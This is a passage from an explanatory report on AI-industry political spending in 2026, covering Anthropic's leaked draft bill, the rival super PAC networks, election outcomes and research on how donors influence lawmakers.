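Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei then wrote that Anthropic had tried to design proposals that slowed frontier labs while helping smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Sacks responded that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would leave new models waiting for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, accepted that large companies can comply with rules more easily, but noted that restaurant chains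 have the same advantage and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

The state laws Anthropic has supported are poor evidence for Sacks's theory, because most of their duties don't apply to startups. The theory is more plausible for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. These models are cheap and compete directly with the ones Anthropic sells access to. In the worked example, a rule that removed this kind of competitor was worth far more to the shareholder than one that closed a startup.

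In July 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an open letter that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). PPC Land reported that critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban Chinese open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated banning open-weight models. Anthropic wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

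Such a test could still be harder for open models to pass. A lab that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw it or block the users who exploit it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The safety argument and Anthropic's commercial interest therefore support the same position on open models, so we can't tell from that position which one motivates the company. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it sells chips to people who run open models.

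### The leaked draft bill

Anthropic's confidential draft bill is a better test, because its text can be compared with what Amodei had recently asked for in public. In his June essay, he proposed regulating frontier AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, would test each model. The government could block or reverse the release of an unsafe one.

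The draft, which Politico published in October, was weaker on both points. Evaluators could certify themselves, according to Hashim, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

Under the draft, if the Commerce Department asked a court to block a model, the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry", Stanciuc reported. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act, mainly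 because it set no standards for evaluators and made a dangerous model much harder to block. Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in other areas, including labs' security and the risk of a model escaping control.

Anthropic's explanation of the draft changed. At first, a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A few days later, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the text translated the company's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted.

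Cimino promised to revise the draft so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He defended the use of a court because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, but agreed that the legal standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government must be able to take a model down before arguing about it.

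In December, Amodei said that he had never read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He accepted responsibility and said the text was not even a first draft of a full bill. That description is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that Congress should act on the text.

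Anthropic also had a reason other than profit to want a judge involved. In June, the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model, and Hashim saw the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. But a court could guard against political abuse without being told to weigh the developer's losses, and fear of the government does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves. Those clauses would help any lab whose model the government wanted to stop, and they are the kind of detail to look for under Yandle's theory.

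Anthropic's work in the states suggests that people who own AI shares may back strict rules. Amodei says the company has promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key role in passing the Illinois law. This is his own account, and it does not show whether any of those bills would let a state stop a release.

### The break with parts of the safety field

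Some of Anthropic's former allies now reject it altogether. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the lab "most likely" to "get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

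An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company remained true to its aim of creating "a race to the top on safety", the idea that a careful lab can succeed commercially and push its competitors to be careful too. If that idea is correct, Anthropic's commercial success makes the world safer, and shareholders who protect the company also protect the public. The protesters believe that Anthropic's success speeds up a dangerous race. Owning shares gives a donor a financial reason to prefer Anthropic's view, whichever side is right. Critics can have interests too. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and it might get more work if the law required such benchmarks.

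The split matters for political money because a ban on recursive self-improvement would probably cost shareholders far more than any law Anthropic has supported. Some lab employees seem willing to discuss slowing down. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison (2026). Many of them probably own shares in their employer. But signing cost them none of that wealth, and paying for a campaign to slow their own lab would be much stronger evidence that they would back strict rules.

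### What donors can do about the conflict

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna removed part of their conflict of interest in 2025 by moving their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. They no longer get richer when the stake gains value, but the nonprofit gets more money to spend. If it supports causes they care about, they still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well. The nonprofit's name is not public, so outsiders can't check who runs it or whether it plans to sell the stake.

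Moskovitz and Tuna also have personal connections to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who once led the funder now called Coefficient Giving, works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, its president. Moving shares does not remove these ties. They also have a reputation to protect as early backers of a lab that promised to be careful, and people could take strict rules as a sign that its promises were not enough.

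Selling the shares and buying other investments removes more of the financial conflict. If the donor in the earlier example sold $18 million of the $20 million stake, a 10 per cent fall in the lab's shares would cost the donor $200,000 instead of $2 million. But federal tax could take up to $4.3 million of the proceeds. Federal officials who have to sell shares to avoid a conflict can postpone that tax by buying government bonds or diversified funds, but private donors can't. A donor who bought an ordinary American index fund would also still be hurt by a rule that slowed AI, because Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are among the largest holdings in those funds.

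Anthropic's founders could sell or give away nearly all their shares without losing their say over the special voting share. Their charitable pledge will reduce their conflict of interest only as they carry it out. Because of the lock-up, some shareholders will still own nearly all their shares when the new Congress starts to debate AI laws.

A donor could also give the shares to an organisation with an independent board and let the board decide which policies to support. The donor could no longer stop a grant that threatened the lab. But donors usually choose the first board members, who may avoid offending someone who could give again. If the organisation keeps the shares, the board has the same conflict of interest that the donor had. The OpenAI Foundation is an extreme case. Its wealth is mostly OpenAI equity, and when the company restructured in 2025, most of the foundation's directors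 also sat on the company's board.

The arrangement would work better if the gift were irrevocable, the board members owned no AI shares, and the organisation sold the stake quickly and published its grants. Donors could also sell the shares they keep for themselves. Even then, a former Anthropic engineer on the board might have friends at the company and find it hard to support a rule that would shut down their work.

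## What happened when rival AI money met in the 2026 elections?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Safety-minded groups spent the most to support Alex Bores, who lost a Democratic primary in New York in June. Among candidates in close general election races, the industry spent the most to support Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina in November. The $79 million total comes from *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), by Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending. It covers only money spent for or against federal candidates, not lobbying or state races.

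### The industry-aligned network

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and other investors (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, lead the network. Federal filings show $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

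The main super PAC passes money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Between April and June 2026 it gave each $10 million and still had $31.5 million in the bank, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Donors who care about a single issue can therefore pay for a liberal advertisement in one district and a conservative one in the next. A related committee, Building the Future, campaigns for data centres.

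### The safety-minded network

Public First's money is harder to trace because much of it passes through a nonprofit. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. The nonprofit, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs. Public First PAC supports both parties, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans.

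Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. It sent $3.3 million of this to Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic committee. The nonprofit gave the committee nearly $10 million in the same months. So about three-quarters of what the committee received from its sister organisations came from people whose names are not in the public record.

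Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February, but the group may not spend that money on elections, so the nearly $10 million presumably came from other donors. Carson has said that those donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

Anthropic may have given a second $20 million. Sledge linked to a July 22 Reuters report about a $20 million donation from Anthropic to a group that supports AI regulation. Five days earlier, Axios had written that Public First Action had already received $20 million. The dates suggest two gifts totaling $40 million, though only the February gift is certain.

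### Other groups that spent money

Smaller committees joined both sides. Technology workers back Guardrails Alliance, which wants strict AI rules and stronger workers' rights. Tomorrow Together supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres. On the industry side, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of Leading the Future. Another group, Innovation Council Action, supports President Trump's approach to AI.

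Meta created its own super PACs in August and September 2025, one for California and another called the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the newsletter Democracy.News. Both are aimed at state politics.

AI companies' PACs and executives also give directly to candidates, in much smaller amounts. White's tracker, Citation Needed, lists $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Such gifts go to people who already have power. Senators John Cornyn and Bill Cassidy received $192,567 and $141,000, but both lost their primaries.

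### Which side had more money?

The industry side raised more, but the safety side spent more on candidates. By November 6, safety-minded and populist committees had spent $44.4 million and industry-aligned ones $27.9 million, according to figures Gage published from Transformer's tracker. The combined $72.3 million is lower than White's total, probably because the two trackers include different committees.

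In late June, the same tracker had shown nearly $28 million from safety-minded and populist groups and $22 million from the industry side. The safety-minded and populist groups therefore spent about $16 million more after the New York primary, while the industry side added about $6 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported the surge in October. Public First's general-election spending can account for little of it, since that spending came to only about $1 million by late October.

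The two main networks had reported raising a little over $200 million by the summer, so they spent less than half of their money on federal candidates. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank, according to a WIRED analysis cited by Stan. Both networks also had to pay staff, and they could spend on state races or issue advertising.

### The fight over Alex Bores

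New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, reliably elects Democrats, so the June 23 Democratic primary effectively decided who would represent it. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, the RAISE Act's main author, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote.

Lasher's win was hardly a victory for opponents of regulation. As a state legislator, he co-sponsored the same AI law as Bores, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). He campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

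Leading the Future had defeated Public First's candidate, but the winner held similar views to the loser, so Public First would still have an ally in Congress. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had also wanted to claim that it elected a champion of AI regulation, and could not.

Reports of how much the AI groups spent on the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million, partly because they count different committees.

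| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $21.3 million | Both main networks, from federal filings |
| Sataua | About $23 million | Both main networks ($8.1 million and about $15 million) |
| Rogelberg | $27 million | Leading the Future ($8 million) and all safety-minded super PACs ($19 million) |
| Sataua | More than $40 million | All outside groups, whatever their interest |

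Sledge's total implies that Public First spent about $13.2 million, nearly $2 million less than the usual figure. Jobs and Democracy received about $13 million from its sister organisations that spring and had $1.3 million left at the end of June, so the lower figure may be more accurate. But the committee could also have had savings from earlier in the year. The larger $27 million total includes other safety-minded committees, such as Dream NYC.

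By Sledge's count, 42 per cent of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries went on Bores. That makes the race important to any account of AI money in 2026, but a poor guide to what such money usually does. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, contributed $10 million to help him. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's spending on attacks totalled about $18 million, close to the $19 million that safety-minded groups spent on Bores, so the two sums could have largely cancelled out.

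The attacks might have helped Bores by making him better known. One advocate told Axios that they had lifted him from single digits, according to *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, which he took as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. Encode backs stricter rules, so it has a reason to make this argument. There is no way to know how Bores would have done without the ads.

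White told Michigan Public before the vote that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Kovacevich agreed, and thought Leading the Future was warning politicians not to push AI rules without consulting the industry, while Public First was promising to help politicians who pushed them. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

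### The other primaries

Leading the Future's candidates did well in the year's first primaries in March. Public First's results were mixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Three of its candidates in Texas went to runoffs. In North Carolina, it spent $1.6 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee, who led her challenger, Nida Allam, by only about 1,000 votes, with a recount to come.

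Money from the AI safety camp helped Foushee, an incumbent on a Democratic commission drawing up a plan to regulate AI, against Allam, who had promised to take on the AI lobby. The race therefore did not simply pit supporters of AI companies against opponents. An opinion piece in The Nation (2026) complained that both AI camps were opposing candidates like Allam.

Two weeks later in Illinois, candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency companies often lost despite millions of dollars in advertising, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026). By late June, AI super PACs had spent money in 35 elections, and Rogelberg concluded that they were getting very little in return.

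### Advertisements that barely mentioned AI

The networks were fighting over AI policy, but most of their advertisements were about something else. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on a television advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress. It called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but didn't mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won the nomination, but his win doesn't show whether Republican primary voters wanted lighter AI rules.

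Safety-minded groups did the same. None of Public First's advertisements for Foushee mentioned AI, according to The Nation. In New York, Leading the Future attacked Bores because his former employer, the software company Palantir, had contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE, according to Winsome Marketing. Joe Lonsdale, a backer of Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. Public First replied that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat.

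Campaigns probably avoided AI because few voters considered it their top issue. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other, but still ranked only 29th. Voters who cared about it were mostly worried. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. An advertisement that praised the industry could therefore have lost votes for its candidate.

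The candidates who did talk about AI often attacked others for receiving AI money. Annie Andrews, the Democrat running against Graham in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Earlier in the year, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He denounced AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his run for the state Senate, and won. Axios reported that he planned to keep working on AI policy.

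Fiefia took a position similar to Bores's in Manhattan, but he did so in conservative Utah, against the wishes of a Republican president, and won without needing $19 million of outside help. But this was one small election, and voters may have chosen him for other reasons. Leading the Future also funded a committee that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida, where AI regulation was in dispute.

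### A quieter general election

After the New York primary, the two main networks sharply cut their spending. By late October, they had spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge calculated that 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. If the same share applied to the two main networks, they would have spent about $3 million on those races.

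Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still reported $34 million in cash. By election day, it had spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In October, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose president was one of the largest donors, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

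The table lists the closest races in which AI groups spent money, using figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. R stands for Republican and D for Democrat.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R), industry side | Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Rogers (R), Alliance for a Better Future | El-Sayed (D) |
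| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Collins (R), Alliance for a Better Future | Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Hinson (R), Alliance for a Better Future | Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Marshall (R), mainly Alliance for a Better Future | Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Ricketts (R), Public First | Ricketts (R) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Marques (R), Public First | Figures (D) |
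| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Evans (R), Public First | Rutinel (D) |
| Florida 25th District | $857,000 for Singer (R), Public First; $260,000 for Moskowitz (D), Leading the Future | Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Flint (R), Leading the Future | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, Guardrails Alliance | Davis (D) |

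The sums cover the whole election cycle, including some spending on primaries. Graham's $4.8 million includes spending on her primary runoff, which is partly why it exceeds the $3 million implied by Sledge's calculation. White put the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million. Andrews beat her by 51.1 per cent to 46.7 per cent.

Party explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats won every race in the table that they contested, and the one Republican who won, Pete Ricketts, faced an independent. Nationally, Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Their Senate win in Kansas was their first there since 1932, and it is very unlikely that $81,000 of AI money caused it or could have prevented it.

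Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. But Republicans backed by Public First also lost in Alabama and Florida, even though it spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future in the Florida race. Its best result was in Colorado, where the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans. Rutinel also had $977,000 of help in his primary from You Can Push Back, a committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen that focuses mainly on AI regulation.

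According to Gage, every candidate that the newer groups opposed lost, six opposed by Tomorrow Together and five by Guardrails Alliance. These groups may have chosen their races well, or their message may have been popular. But at least one of the eleven, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, was a Republican running in a very bad year for Republicans and might have lost anyway. Measuring the groups' effect would require comparing the candidates they opposed with similar candidates they didn't oppose.

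White's figures also seem to show that AI money favoured Democrats, by $50.2 million to $28.8 million. Much of that gap comes from the New York primary, where attacks on Bores count as help for other Democrats. Without the $21 million to $27 million that AI groups spent there, the two parties' totals are similar, or the Republican total is slightly higher.

### Did voters care about AI?

In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters could name several factors, however, and more of them cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but they considered it unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional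 elections. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also doubted that AI had decided people's votes outside certain local contests.

The clearest of those contests were about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need to train and run their models. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. They were voting directly on construction near their homes, so party loyalty and the qualities of a candidate complicate the results much less than in the races for Congress.

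Even these votes are weak evidence of what people think about frontier AI laws. A person may oppose a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity bills and have no opinion on whether the government should test AI models. Some supporters of strict AI rules may welcome a data centre in their town. But the measures could hurt the industry more than any defeat in Congress. Hashim reported a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

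### The Delaware companies

The Intercept found that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Super PACs must report whom they pay so the public can see how they spend donors' money. If a committee pays a new company, which then pays advertising firms or consultants, the committee's report may show only the first payment. Campaigns often use middlemen to buy advertising, and the allegation does not establish that anyone broke the law. But the $30 million exceeds the $27.9 million that the industry side reported spending on federal candidates. The two sums may overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice.

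Public First's records are incomplete about who gave the money. Leading the Future names its large donors, but the Delaware companies may hide who ultimately received its money.

### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs like to advertise the share of their candidates who won. Suppose one spends $100,000 on each of 18 safe seats and $2 million on each of two close races. If its candidates win all the safe seats and lose both close races, it can claim a 90 per cent success rate, although it spent 69 per cent of its money on the two races it lost.

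White counted 171 contests in 2026 in which AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent money. The result was never in serious doubt in 105 of them, which received only 18 per cent of the money. In a later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that the committees had won all the races they were bound to win, but that most of their money in competitive races had backed losing candidates. Her totals combine the two industries, and the cryptocurrency groups, whose methods the AI networks copied, spent more than twice as much as the AI groups. A quarter of all the money went to one Senate race in Ohio, where AI groups were not the main spenders.

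Counting only close races would be fairer, but it still would not measure the money's effect. Committees choose whom to support after looking at polls, so their candidates tend to be strong already. White found that none of the main networks had backed an underdog. Think Big, for example, spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary where he led by 15 to 20 points. A committee can also spend heavily because its candidate is in trouble, which makes its money look useless even if it narrowed the defeat.

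White thinks the committees spend money in safe seats to buy or reward loyalty, since the candidate will be in Congress whatever happens. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that the industry may want only "a few friends in Congress", because a small number of members can sometimes stop a bill that most of their colleagues support.

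## Does political money change what lawmakers do about AI?

AI donors could get the laws they want even if they lose most of the elections they spend money on. Political money can persuade voters, help decide who wins, change how members of Congress vote, or deter them from raising a subject. Researchers have good evidence that big donors help candidates win, and some evidence that donors find it easier to meet powerful officials. They have weaker evidence that money changes lawmakers' votes, and hardly any that it deters lawmakers from raising a subject, because a legislator who decides not to propose a bill leaves no record. None of this research is about AI, so applying it to AI laws takes some guesswork.

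### Persuading voters

Leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits change very few minds in a general election. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a random selection of voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of similar voters it did not contact. Contact in the last two months before the election raised a candidate's support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact persuades about one voter in 800, so a group that reached 100,000 people would gain about 125 votes.

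The researchers argued that most voters follow the party label and have already heard the arguments they care about by autumn. Contacting voters earlier sometimes changed their minds, but the effect had disappeared when researchers checked again closer to the election. Campaigns did better when the opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding voters who might switch.

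Voters can't use party labels to choose in primaries and ballot measures. Campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points in ballot measures and 4.5 points in primaries. The figure for primaries comes from only seven estimates, and its margin of error ranges from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4. A group that reached 50,000 primary voters might gain about 2,250 votes, but the data are also consistent with a loss of 700 or a gain of 5,200. AI groups have a reason to concentrate on primaries, as they did in 2026, but the strategy may not work.

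Few of the experiments tested television, where later research has found larger effects. Battaglini and colleagues cite work on presidential elections in which about 22 extra advertisements per voter raised a candidate's share of the vote by half a percentage point. Each airing seems to move two to four times as many votes in races for governor, the House and the Senate, probably because voters know less about the candidates. Effects of this size can decide a very close race, but they probably would not have been enough for Darline Graham to win in South Carolina, where she lost by more than four points.

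A rich committee can also find out which ads work. In 2018 and 2020, Democratic campaigns showed hundreds of their ads to random samples of voters before airing them. Some ads persuaded far more people than others, and the usual theories about tone, emotion and choice of speaker did little to predict which. A committee that can afford to test 20 versions and air the best one gets more votes for each dollar than one that has to guess.

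### Why researchers study dead donors

Donors' choices distort the evidence on how money affects votes in Congress as well as elections, because donors prefer candidates who already agree with them. If an investor who opposes licensing for AI models gives to a senator who then votes against licensing, the senator might have voted the same way without the money.

Studying donors' deaths avoids much of this problem, because the timing of a death has nothing to do with the candidate's prospects or the bills before Congress. If candidates do worse than usual after losing a donor, the loss is a likely cause.

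Battaglini and colleagues studied House elections using deaths among the 1,000 largest donors in each election cycle. They compared each candidate's results after a donor's death with the same candidate's results in other years. After a donor died, a candidate's chance of winning fell by 2.8 percentage points on average, and the drop was about ten times as large in close races as in others. Candidates' share of the vote fell by 0.3 points on average and by 1.2 points in close races.

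The researchers tested other explanations for the pattern. Before the donor's death, candidates who lost a donor had been doing no worse than other candidates. When a big donor died who lived in a candidate's state but had never given to that candidate, the death had no detectable effect, so the connection between donor and candidate seems to matter.

When a top donor died, much of the harm to the candidate came from losing other people's support. Other top donors gave less, and outside groups spent about $8,700 less on supportive advertising. Members of Congress who had lost a donor were invited to about 20 per cent fewer events on trips paid for by interest groups. Only about one candidate in five found a new top donor within a year.

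These results are some of the best evidence that donors affect elections, but they may exaggerate what new AI money can do. A donor's death ends a relationship that has often lasted for most of a politician's career, while an AI super PAC may start spending a few weeks before a primary. Losing an old friend who makes introductions could hurt a candidate far more than a stranger's advertisements would help. The main estimates also leave out anyone who ran only once, so they provide little evidence about newcomers. But a donor's family may keep giving after the death, in which case the results would understate donors' importance.

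### Changing votes in Congress

Donors also seem to influence what politicians do in office. Battaglini and colleagues found that members of Congress voted more like the rest of their party and sponsored bills on a narrower range of subjects after one of their top donors died. This suggests that donors get politicians to take up issues they would otherwise ignore. While the donor was alive, about half of the members sponsored a bill in a policy area related to the donor's company. Three-quarters of those members sponsored no such bill in the next Congress.

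That last comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers sorted bills into 20 broad subjects, such as health and defence, and politicians often change subjects for reasons unrelated to donors. The figure would be more informative if compared with how often members whose donors were still alive dropped a subject. The finding suggests that a committed donor could get an AI bill introduced, which is much easier than getting it passed.

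*Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) examines how Congress as a whole changed after the 2010 rulings that allowed unlimited gifts to super PACs. The top 1 per cent of donors supplied 7.4 per cent of federal campaign money before the rulings and 22.7 per cent by 2018. The share from the top 0.1 per cent rose from 2.3 to 15.5 per cent.

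To see whether votes in Congress changed too, the researchers compared answers from a large national survey, which asks people how they would vote on particular bills, with the votes of each person's own representative and senators. After 2010, members agreed with voters in the top three income groups 2.1 percentage points more often, and with voters in the bottom three groups 4.2 points less often. For example, if members had agreed with each group 54 per cent of the time before, they would now agree with richer voters 56.1 per cent of the time and with poorer voters 49.8 per cent, a gap of 6.3 points.

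Members of both parties moved in this direction. But the survey's highest income group starts at $150,000 a year, so its "wealthy" voters include many doctors and engineers who have never made a large political donation. Comparing votes before and after 2010 also reflects other changes from around that time, including which bills Congress voted on. Babenko and colleagues still found the same pattern after allowing for the financial crisis, changes in turnout and the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that helped Republicans win the House in 2010.

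Members who relied more on the biggest donors had moved further towards richer voters. The researchers then used 338 donor deaths to test whether the money itself was responsible. The pattern held, but it was statistically significant only when they gave recent deaths more weight than older ones. That weighting is reasonable because politicians gradually replace lost donors, but a finding that depends on it is less secure. The 6.3-point figure was calculated without using the deaths.

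The shift towards richer voters was more than twice as large on taxes and spending as on other subjects. The researchers attribute this to rich Americans mostly agreeing about economic policy. Rich people with a stake in AI disagree about AI regulation, so they may win over individual members on each side without moving Congress as a whole.

### What a donation does for a meeting request

Donors may need only a conversation with the right person to influence what a lawmaker does. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether being a donor makes such a conversation easier to get. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members, all of them campaign donors, had agreed to attend.

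The group told a random third of the offices that the visitors were donors. It sent the other offices the same email but called the visitors constituents. The table shows how many offices in each group offered a meeting with someone at a given level or above.

| Most senior person offered | Offices told "donors" (64) | Offices told "constituents" (127) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 5 (7.8%) | 3 (2.4%) |
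| Chief of staff or above | 8 (12.5%) | 3 (2.4%) |
| Any senior official | 12 (18.8%) | 7 (5.5%) |
| Anyone at all | 31 (48.4%) | 55 (43.3%) |

Being a donor made little difference to whether people got a meeting, but it strongly affected whom they met. The gap in meetings with chiefs of staff was very unlikely to be due to chance, although it came from only 11 meetings. The evidence about meetings with members of Congress is less certain.

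The email did not say that the visitors had given to that politician, or how much. Someone who has given $1 million to help a member win would presumably get a warmer welcome. But the experiment can't show whether meetings change laws. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and Congress never voted on it.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how local governments in five states responded to public records requests and found no evidence that donors had an advantage. But officials have a legal duty to answer those requests. Donations probably matter more when officials are free to choose whom they help, such as when a chief of staff decides which meetings to accept.

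A meeting with a congressional office is most useful while the text of a bill can still change. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, access is valuable mainly because it lets groups influence how legislators draft a bill and amend it in committee. Few congressional offices employ anyone who can judge a technical definition in an AI bill. A lab's lobbyist or a safety group's researcher can offer that expertise, and a donation may help them reach someone senior enough to use it.

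### Fairshake and the fear of being next

Some political money may work as a threat. In a theory that Battaglini and colleagues discuss, an interest group can influence politicians without giving them anything, by threatening to fund their opponents if they oppose it. Suppose a committee has $100 million and is willing to spend $10 million per race. It can attack only ten members of Congress, but hundreds may worry about being among them. If they all stay quiet, the committee gets what it wants and keeps its money.

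Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, is the best-known recent example. According to Sledge, it built a huge reserve, used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and supported allies in both parties. Leading the Future copied the model. The two groups share a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz, and a strategist, Josh Vlasto.

Fairshake and two affiliated committees spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. They spent about $10 million of it attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat who came third in California's Senate primary. The advertisements criticised her campaign donations and did not mention crypto. In Ohio, the committees spent about $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate's banking committee.

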